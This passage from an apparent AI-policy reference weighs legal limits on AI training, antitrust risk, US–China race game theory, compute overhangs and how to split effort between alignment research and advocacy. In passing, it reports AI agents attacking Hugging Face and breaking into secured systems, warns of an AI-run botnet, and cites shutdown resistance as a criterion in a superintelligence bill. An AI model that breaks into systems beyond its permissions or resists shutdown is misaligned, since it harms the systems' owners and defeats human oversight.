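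Congress can reduce this problem without first deciding who is sincere. Wiblin wants it to question company staff under oath, including about safety tests whose results were too embarrassing to publish. Independent research would also help, because companies with a stake in the law would no longer be the only source of either alarming or reassuring findings.

When companies support a bill, legislators should also check whom it would regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes a model in which weak rules that apply only to businesses adapting a general-purpose AI system can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both those businesses and the original developer improve safety and performance. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation itself could use accurate safety findings to argue for the first kind of law, even though that law could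 make products less safe.

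## How limits on training change competition between developers

If a company slows down alone, customers and researchers can move to a rival that kept going, which leaves the slower company with less money for safety work and less influence over the industry. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) quotes AI company employees who wrote in July of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

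If a law makes every company do the same safety work before a training run, no company falls behind its competitors by doing it. OpenAI used this argument for common standards in its November essay. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the claim that such standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage". But a law removes the disadvantage only for the work it requires, so a company that tests for three months when the law requires one still falls two months behind companies that do only the minimum.

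Without a legal limit on training, a careful company can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" or "dropping out of the race". Burning a lead is the company's version of the surgical pause: it uses its lead over rivals to slow down for safety. In a close race, it has little lead to use. A company that drops out can put its whole staff on safety research and publish the results, but its rivals go on building the systems that worried it. Carlsmith thinks it is natural for a government to step in, because one of the main jobs of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors can't.

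According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that the market already gives companies a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is reasonable for harm to customers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using them.

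Amodei makes a better case for voluntary action, in the form of what he calls the "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. This may work well for practices that demand little of a company. It seems less likely to persuade one to give up months of progress, and Amodei now wants a law as well. In early November, ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite calls to slow down.

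### The antitrust problem

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but American competition law makes that risky. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act can forbid. Exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in federal court in California. They asked to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. A few public posts look like weak evidence of a binding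 deal. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers will take even a weak case seriously.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in 1961, in a case between railroads and truckers, that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together for legislation. Companies that want everyone to slow down therefore take much less legal risk by campaigning for a law than by making a deal with each other.

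Antitrust lawyers disagree about how much legal risk a private deal carries. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge believes the companies have hurt their own case by how they presented their plans, Clubic reports. Competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose, so he thinks the companies should have emphasized joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs.

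Clubic also cites a case in which the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion. The companies had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows how lawful joint research can lead to an unlawful agreement. It isn't a close comparison, though, because the carmakers held back an improvement that would have benefited the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back capability for the sake of safety.

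Under antitrust law, developers can defend sharing safety research much more easily than agreeing on a pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which American antitrust authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. The statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk to them. The present law therefore lets rivals cooperate on alignment research but discourages them from agreeing to slow development so that they have time to use it.

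Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was very wary of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was adequate and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under the protection of a waiver.

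A statute would address Gomez's concern better than a waiver, because legislators would set the pace in public and companies would only comply. It could still favour large companies, but courts and voters would at least know the rule.

### A race between two countries

A national law can't bind a foreign rival, but Carlsmith thinks it may be easier for two competing countries to avoid a race than people often assume. In his example, if a country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, there is a 50% risk of human extinction, and otherwise that country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the country values the world that follows less than one it leads but more than one its rival leads.

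The best choice depends on how much a government values leading. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on that, so suppose a government scores extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50 and a shared world at 75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives the government's expected score.

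| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Government rushes | 50 | 35 |

If the rival holds back, rushing lowers the government's score from 67.5 to 50, because the chance to lead isn't worth 40 extra points of extinction risk. If the rival rushes, holding back lowers the score from 35 to 20. So each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all wait for it, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

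In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. A treaty then has to punish cheating, because governments would otherwise gain from it. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to convince each government that the other will comply, which is much easier.

The same arithmetic shows which beliefs would change the game.

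| What the government believes | Rushes alone | Both hold back | Both rush | Holds back alone | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 50 | 67.5 | 35 | 20 | Do what the rival does |
| Its own system carries a 30% risk and its rival's 40% | 70 | 67.5 | 50 | 30 | Rush |
| A world led by its rival is as bad as extinction, and a shared world scores 50 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 0 | Rush |
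| Holding back lowers the risk only to 40% | 50 | 45 | 35 | 20 | Rush |
| AI carries no risk of extinction | 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 | Rush |
| If both rush, each system adds its own independent risk | 50 | 67.5 | 15 | 20 | Hold back |

A government that is confident in its own engineers, very afraid of its rival, or doubtful that delay helps is in a prisoner's dilemma. It will rush without a treaty, but would gain from one that stopped both sides. A government that sees no danger gains nothing from such a treaty and, as Carlsmith points out, may not want to sign it. The last row reflects his suggestion that holding back can be the only rational choice if a second project makes extinction more likely without improving the outcome enough to justify the added risk.

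Alignment research can make an agreement to delay easier or harder to keep. Good research during a joint delay makes it easier, because the further the risk falls, the less a government has to trust its rival. With Carlsmith's figures, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. If research during the delay cut the risk only to 20%, the government would need to be 60% sure, and if the risk stayed above a third, no amount of trust would be enough. But research that makes a *rushed* system safer can undermine the agreement, because once the risk of rushing alone drops below 32.5%, rushing becomes the better choice even if the rival holds back. The same can happen in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race model.

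The scores are invented, and real governments contain people who disagree about all of this. Leaders' public statements aren't encouraging. President Trump's "hoax" remark, if he means it, puts him in the row with no risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow* reports that Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as a response to Chinese competition. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Those remarks are closer to the third row. Yet the White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauds. Carlsmith warns that predictions of cheating can be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects its rival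 to rush has good reason to rush first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, studies two countries of unequal strength. Each would pause if losing control of AI were bad enough, with one threshold for pausing alongside its rival and another for pausing while its rival races. Depending on these thresholds, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will take advantage, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has a stake in the subject, but two of these four outcomes are bad for its cause.

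The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in that last case, because he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to stop it from catching up. According to the article, the leader and laggard leave this pattern in the model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, alarming alignment findings could do more than another round of chip controls to bring about a joint limit, provided Chinese officials believe the findings. Chip controls would still gain time if persuasion failed.

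### If only the careful developers stop

A limit on training could leave the least careful developers ahead. Within one country, this shouldn't happen often if the law applies to everyone able to train a dangerous model. Carlsmith expects a serious national ban to deter most people, and notes that governments already forbid some research on pathogens and chemical weapons. He admits that people would be more tempted to break an AI law and that it might be harder to enforce.

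The danger is more serious between countries. In Carlsmith's example, two countries with equal chances of winning a race face an average extinction risk of 55%. If the more careful one stops and the other continues, the risk rises to 60%, so a law that stopped only the careful country would make everyone less safe.

However, the careful country can use the time for alignment research and give the results away. If that research cut the rival's risk from 60% to below 55%, stopping would reduce the danger of extinction, though the country would still lose the race. This depends on the rival using the research. A rushed developer would probably adopt a method that also made its models more useful, but might ignore one that slowed them down or needed a lot of computing power.

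A rival may also slow down when the leader does. Followers learn from the leader's papers, hire its former staff and train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. If the leader stops producing better models, they have less to copy, so a limit in the leading country could slow other countries a little without their consent, at least until they caught up with its last model.

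### If authoritarian states catch up

Amodei rejects a general pause mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to the Indian Express, his conditions for slowing down include restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and strengthening protection against model theft and distillation.

Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that limits on training could shrink democratic countries' lead in AI, and he thinks people in AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. A treaty could in principle hold every country at its current level. In practice, he says, democracies could easily lose some or all of their lead, because their own laws restrict them more tightly, because a joint limit gives others time to catch up, or because foreign inspectors learn their technical secrets.

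Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the supposed danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these other factors, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

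*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs that make a race for superintelligence look necessary also make it catastrophically dangerous. A race makes sense if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage gives rivals a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Such an advantage would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control.

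These arguments are strong against a race to full superintelligence. They are weaker against seeking a modest lead in hacking or weapons design, which could matter a great deal in a war even if no one lost control of an AI. A government can reasonably want both that kind of lead and a joint limit on the most powerful systems. Those aims conflict if the limit covers all AI systems, so negotiators have a reason to set it high enough to exclude those used in ordinary military competition.

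The need for verification restricts what the United States and China can agree on. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. The SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as a model, limited missiles that satellites could count. He describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the levels in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites cannot measure how fast AI systems are improving their successors. Inspectors inside a data centre might get some idea, but both countries would have to admit them.

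### The overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, algorithms or knowledge that builds up under a limit and allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. Suppose that during a two-year ban on larger training runs, companies double their stock of chips every year, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. When the ban ends, the companies have 4 times the chips and need an eighth of the compute for the same performance. They could then start a run with 32 times the effective compute of the last one, without having studied any model in between.

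This could cancel part of the benefit of the delay. Researchers would have had two years to study the old models, but the next model would be far beyond anything they had tested. Carlsmith is also concerned that a civilisation might be unprepared for several years of AI progress arriving at once.

Much of this is avoidable. A law could allow a 32-fold increase one doubling at a time, with an examination after each of the five. Carlsmith prefers restraint at every new level of capability to a single pause followed by a return to the old race. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger runs, although demand for running existing models might keep orders high. And if alignment researchers use the two-year delay well, they begin the next stage with better methods than they would have had in an uninterrupted race.

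A limit is dangerous if it ends suddenly. If a treaty collapses or a court strikes down a law, nobody will enforce the five steps. Governments could reduce the possible jump by limiting the stock of chips as well as the size of training runs, but that would cost the industry much more and make the law harder to pass.

### Who would hold the power to enforce it

Carlsmith's greatest worry about capability restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about national regulators, since the Federal Aviation Administration can decide whether an aeroplane is safe without building any. An AI regulator could similarly approve training runs by several competing companies without owning a model itself.

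Countries have no neutral authority above them to enforce a limit on training. They might merge their projects into one international programme, which would put the most powerful AI in a single organisation. Alternatively, one country or alliance might become strong enough to impose the limit on everyone else. In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith quotes, Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies that gained military superiority through AI and offered to share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Such a coalition could enforce the limit, but other countries would have to trust it not to use its superiority for anything else.

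Monitoring also creates a danger of intrusive surveillance. Inspectors can watch large data centres without learning much about ordinary people, but a government would have to watch researchers and their computers far more closely to be highly confident that nobody was secretly developing better algorithms. Carlsmith finds the prospect of such surveillance extremely frightening, even if AI systems did it in a way that protected some privacy.

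A treaty may also need to be backed by force, in case a country expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden training run. Carlsmith mentions the idea of building the approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement broke down. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage alone will keep rival countries from pushing ahead. Carlsmith thinks such a standoff would be dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while nobody has a good defence against sabotage.

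An unrestrained race concentrates power too, because the winner might be a single company or government with an enormous advantage. Altman has warned of power concentrating in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A delay would give legislatures and courts time to adapt, and a treaty could divide oversight among several bodies and expire unless its members renewed it. But Carlsmith notes that the distribution of power can get worse during a pause, whereas the technical knowledge used in alignment research rarely does. A government could use the delay to entrench itself.

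These dangers grow the more complete and permanent a limit is meant to be. A rule that covers only the largest data centres needs fairly little surveillance, but more people can evade it.

### How long a limit on compute can hold

The time such a rule can buy depends on how much compute escapes it and how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the leading developer stops, and a rival with a fraction *f* of its compute keeps going. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given performance by *g* each year, the rival catches up after

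T = log(1/f) / log(g) years.

A rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute and gains sixfold each year needs about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years) to make up the tenfold difference.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of a halving every eight months, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team put it at 16 to 60 times.

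| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Rival with 10% of the compute | Rival with 1% | 10%, if the limit halves the pace of progress | 1%, if the limit halves the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 53 months | 53 months | 106 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months | 31 months | 62 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 20 months | 40 months |
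| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 13 months | 27 months |

At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a rival limited to 1% of the leader's compute would need more than four years to match what the leader can train today, compared with about 13 months at the fastest. MIRI's higher figures are a problem for its own draft treaty, because they imply that a training run under the treaty's cap could match today's 10^26 FLOP runs in 13 to 20 months, rather than a little over four years.

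The estimates partly depend on what researchers count. A measure that includes better data, longer reasoning and distillation from stronger models will show faster progress than one that covers only pretraining. The broader measure is probably more relevant to a rival trying to catch up, because the rival can use all of those methods.

A limit would itself slow the rate of progress. The rival would have fewer researchers, fewer chips for experiments, fewer published results to learn from and no newer frontier model to copy, and a secret project couldn't recruit openly. If these constraints halved the pace of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, every time in the table would double, as the last two columns show. Nobody knows whether half is the right figure. AI systems that do research could speed progress up, especially if the rival is allowed to run as many of them as it likes.

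The rival's share of compute can also change. A rival that started with 10% and doubled its chips every year would catch up in 16 months instead of 27, if algorithms improved at the slowest rate. A thief who copied the leader's weights would catch up that day. Chip controls and the security work that companies did during their 2026 pauses therefore affect how long a legal limit lasts.

The formula gives the time until the rival matches the leader's last model, which may differ from the time until a dangerous system exists. If the leader stops when a dangerous system would still take 10 times as much effective compute, the rival has to make up that factor too. With a sixfold yearly gain, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute would then need 31 months instead of 15. Stopping a factor of ten earlier adds the same delay as confiscating nine-tenths of the rival's chips and is probably much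 easier, but it leaves alignment researchers with a weaker model to study.

### A deadline for alignment research

Under a leaky limit, alignment researchers have until a rival catches up, which the table suggests could take anywhere from seven months to several years. Suppose the risk from building a dangerous system starts at 50% and researchers halve it every year. The risk would fall to 33% after seven months, 21% after 15 months, and about 2% after 53 months. If halving the risk took ten years, it would still be 37% after 53 months.

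A short, imperfect limit can therefore be worth having if research is fast, but the limit must be much tighter if research is slow. This is a reason to doubt proposals for a ban lasting decades unless they explain how governments would control algorithms. It is also a reason to have methods, staff and computing power ready before a limit begins. If researchers spent the first six months of a 15-month limit hiring people and arranging access to models, they would lose 40% of the time.

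An agreement to limit training can fail sooner if governments expect it to fail. Carlsmith fears that countries may agree to limit compute and still race in secret on algorithms, because they can't check what each other's researchers are doing. If each country expects the agreement to fail in two years, it has a reason to prepare for that, perhaps to cheat a little early, or never to sign. Visible progress on safety could help, since a government is more likely to keep waiting if it can see that the wait is achieving something.

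Alignment research done while a limit is in force will help only if the developer that eventually exceeds the limit uses it. That developer will probably be one that ignored the limit, and it may have little contact with alignment researchers. Companies that obey the limit can make it more likely to use the research by publishing safety methods that don't also make models more capable, and by making those methods cheap enough for a careless rival to adopt.

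## How to divide effort between research and advocacy

Donors, researchers and campaigners who worry about AI divide their limited money and time very differently between alignment research and legal limits on training. Some devote almost everything to winning a worldwide ban. Others take the danger just as seriously but oppose a halt, and a third group works on both research and legal limits. Their political opponents want few limits of any kind.

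### A ban first

MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment from 2000 until about 2022, then put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have made governments more likely to act. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) writes that the new objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less will be enough.

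Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, put the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
2. People at present levels of intelligence can't work out how to align it.
3. Governments can stop its development everywhere, for long enough.
4. Enhanced humans could then solve the problem.

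The book states the first premise as a near certainty, while MIRI (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome". The difference matters because someone who gives present methods even a 20% chance of working has a reason to fund work to improve them.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors having governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. They would use it later for a coordinated halt. Carlsmith's "building the brakes" is much the same idea, so people who disagree about a ban can still work together on building it.

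MIRI's leaders claim that extra money and effort will do far more good if they go towards a ban, but MIRI does not want to forbid alignment research. It still funds a small amount of its own, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave most alignment research legal.

### Enhancing human intelligence

The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Scientists would have to learn how to produce people more intelligent than today's geniuses, and those people would then have to solve alignment. If the science took 5 years, the enhanced children took 20 years to grow up and their research took another 10, the ban would have to last 35 years. A ban with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 34% chance of lasting that long. Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up. If it took 10 years to develop and the emulated researchers needed only two more, the ban's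 chance of lasting long enough would rise to 69%. All these durations are guesses, and emulation could easily take much longer than 10 years.

Enhanced people might also be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for fearing a powerful AI apply quite directly to humans whose values differ from other people's. One commenter on Bourgon's post worries that even a very kind person, if emulated and made superintelligent, could destroy everyone else by accident. Another suggests enhancing many people slowly so that nobody gets far ahead of the rest, which sounds sensible but would take more time.

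If enhancement is what makes a ban worthwhile, there may be a case for funding it now. One commenter in the same discussion argues that a pause will probably be short or fragile, so researchers should build up the enhancement field beforehand. Another replies that the pause has to come first because emulation is many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years. Both could be right, in which case the strategy needs money for enhancement as well as for the campaign. In a detailed fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes its work on communications, governance and a little alignment, but mentions no work on enhancement.

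Either of two discoveries should change these campaigners' minds. One is that present researchers can solve alignment, which they might show by correctly predicting, over several generations of models, how well a method will work on stronger ones. The other is that no ban can last long enough for enhancement to work. This second discovery wouldn't make alignment any easier, but it would remove much of the reason for preferring a ban to research.

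### Careful development without a halt

Amodei wants to put effort into research and careful development, and he rejects a general halt. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold models back when something looks wrong, so it is a mistake to treat those odds as fixed. A company that does these things well can also push its rivals to do the same through the "race to the top". He expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

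On this view, an alignment researcher can do a great deal of good inside a leading company. But Amodei admits the strategy has a built-in tension, since a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. The overall effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic.

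Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if AI couldn't be built safely would mean more if he said in advance what finding would persuade him that it couldn't. One example would be independent auditors finding serious hidden faults in two successive models after the company's own tests had missed them. He would have less reason to worry about authoritarian states if China accepted inspectors and a joint limit held for a year or two.

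Belrose rejected a pause for a different reason, arguing that researchers need stronger models to learn from. The best test of her view is whether researchers studying existing models keep making discoveries that carry over to new ones. If they do, a pause would harm research much less than she feared.

### Research and limits together

Carlsmith supports serious effort on both research and advocacy. His case depends less on how likely either is to succeed than on what extra effort would achieve. He would ask how much the work can raise the probability of success, how valuable success would be and what the same effort could do elsewhere. So when critics say that an international agreement will never happen, he replies that a small increase in a small probability may still be worth a lot. He values technical work for a similar reason, because he sees realistic futures, with and without much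 restraint, in which it makes a meaningful difference.

He describes a lack of political will as the first and most central obstacle to serious restraint, but he thinks this could change drastically as AI starts to affect people's lives. To show that humanity can make enormous efforts when it is frightened enough, he borrows a comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. However, an enemy army is much easier to recognise than a misaligned AI.

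Carlsmith says he would move towards MIRI's strategy if he became confident that only a very long ban could save humanity. He could also turn against the available limits if he learned that they would concentrate too much power or give authoritarian states too much of an advantage. He accepts that he might oppose them even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remained.

### Ordinary progress with few limits

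Opponents of strict limits expect developers to correct faults as they appear and think heavy regulation would do more harm than good. Londono (2026) makes a similar case for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Because strict bills would have to survive President Trump's veto, he sees an opening for light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The administration's position is firmer. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures on national security risks.

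Most of these opponents want some rules. Josh Vlasto, a leader of the industry-funded group Leading the Future, told CNBC that lawmakers urgently need to settle on the right regulatory structure. An industry that expects regulation would rather have it written while its political allies hold power.

Opponents would change their minds only if they learned that some faults do irreversible damage before anyone can correct them. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle this, because OpenAI made repairs afterwards but had missed the warning signs for months. Amodei's September warning about an internet-wide botnet run by AI agents is a better test. If nothing like that happens by late 2027, his opponents will have only a little more reason for confidence, because he said that it could happen, not that it would. Even a much smaller botnet would count heavily against their view if nobody could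 shut it down.

### What an extra effort is worth

The following example is this reference's own illustration. Suppose that the world is one of three kinds, and nobody knows which. In world A, alignment research is enough by itself. In world B, people need both research and a short limit on training. In world C, only a long ban helps. Let r be the chance that research succeeds, s the chance that a short limit succeeds and b the chance that a long ban succeeds. If worlds A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the overall chance of success is

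P = 0.3r + 0.4rs + 0.3b.

Now suppose r is 0.5 and s is 0.1. Raising r by one percentage point adds 0.3 + 0.4s, or 0.34 points, to P. Raising s by one point adds 0.4r, or 0.20 points, and raising b by one point adds 0.30. For someone with these beliefs, research and a long ban are about equally worth improving.

A pessimist might give the three worlds probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.065 for research, 0.075 for a short limit and 0.80 for a long ban. A point on b is worth about twelve times as much as a point on r, although the pessimist agrees with the first person about r and s.

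Costs can reverse this. If $10 million would raise r by 2 points or b by 0.1 points, research adds 0.13 points to the pessimist's P and the ban adds 0.08, so the pessimist should fund research. If the same money would raise b by half a point, the ban adds 0.40 points and is clearly the better choice. Someone with the first set of beliefs should choose research in both cases, because for them it adds 0.68 points to P. Nobody knows the real costs, and campaigners and researchers each tend to be optimistic about how much their own work would achieve for the money.

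Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about these probabilities and costs. Yudkowsky and Soares put nearly all the probability on world C. Carlsmith spreads his more widely and thinks effort can change all three probabilities. Amodei sees considerable promise in research and some in a slower pace, but he thinks a general ban would do harm, so for him the value of raising b could be negative. The opponents of limits believe in a fourth world, D, where things go well without special effort. If D has a probability of 90%, every value in the example falls to a tenth. The value of research relative to a ban stays the same, but a costly law becomes much harder to justify.

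The example also shows that research and limits can be complements without this mattering much to how someone divides effort. With the first set of beliefs, raising r by 20 points adds 6.8 points to P, and raising s by 20 points adds 4. Raising both adds 12.4, only 1.6 points more than the sum of the separate gains. The choice between research and advocacy then depends far more on which world seems likely and what the money can buy than on how well the two work together.

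### Doing both as insurance

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is may not be a good reason to split money between research and advocacy, though people often defend a mixture as insurance against being wrong. Someone who gives even odds to the two sets of beliefs above can average the values, which gives 0.20 for research, 0.14 for a short limit and 0.55 for a long ban. If each extra dollar always did the same amount of good, that person should put every dollar into whichever option came out best after allowing for cost. Investors spread their money to avoid a bad year, but here only one outcome matters, and spreading the money doesn't make it more likely.

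A better reason to spread money is that the first dollars usually do more than the last. Suppose that four times the money buys only twice the effect, and that the effects are too small to change the values in the example. To find the best split, multiply each option's value by how much a given sum of money advances it, then square the result. Each option's share should be proportional to that number.

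| Probabilities of worlds A, B and C | How easily money moves each chance | Research | Short limit | Long ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | All equally | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| Even odds on both sets | All equally | 11% | 5% | 83% |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | All equally | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Research and short limit 5 times more easily than long ban | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Even odds on both sets | Research and short limit 5 times more easily than long ban | 57% | 26% | 17% |
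| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | Research and short limit 5 times more easily than long ban | 12% | 16% | 72% |

Spending anywhere from 1% to 73% of the money on research can be reasonable. The pessimist's strategy of funding only a ban makes sense if a long ban is about as easy to advance as a research breakthrough. But if the ban is five times harder to advance, more than a quarter of the money should go to something other than the ban.

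These shares describe the whole field. A small donor can't change them much and does best by giving to whatever the field neglects most. A single campaign may also change both s and b, since a politician who learns to take a short limit seriously may later support a longer one.

### Other reasons to do both

Advocates gain credibility from people who understand the technology, because opponents find it harder to dismiss those who build AI systems as ignorant of them. When Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their superintelligence ban, employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the most likely outcome on the present path is "an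 existential catastrophe for humanity".

But campaigners can get attention without new research. According to MIRI, several members of Congress said that Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book had affected their thinking. Technical knowledge seems to matter more once officials want details. A Canadian parliamentary committee invited Bourgon to testify, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers asked Aaron Scher to speak about verifying limits on AI. All this comes from MIRI, which admits that it doesn't yet know how much of this attention will lead to action.

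Political will may also appear suddenly. Wiblin thinks that after another shocking incident, willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times what it is now, and that the following days and weeks could be the most important in AI policy. If the value of a finished draft rises in proportion to support, a one-in-five chance of a tenfold rise makes the draft worth 2.8 times as much on average as it would be without that chance. An advocate who waits for the incident before hiring technical staff will probably miss those weeks. Wiblin still wants some people to work on today's bills, partly because doing so builds experience and relationships.

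The Sanders–Casar bill shows why legislators need technical advice before a crisis. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, it would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Taken literally, this rule would stop many alignment experiments on the largest existing models, including attempts to make them behave better, unless an exemption allowed them. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, which might include the AI agents that some researchers want to use for alignment work. If the bill became law in this form, it could prevent much of the alignment research that a pause would otherwise allow time for.

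The bill's ban also needs technical work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. AI companies already use their models to speed up research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that exist now. If a system had to meet all of them, examiners would need a good test of whether a model resists being shut down.

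The length of the pause would depend on how soon the department could write its rules. Tested standards could shorten it from years to months. A campaigner who wants the longest possible pause might therefore prefer to leave the standards unwritten, while someone who wants the time used well should start writing them now.

### The costs of doing both

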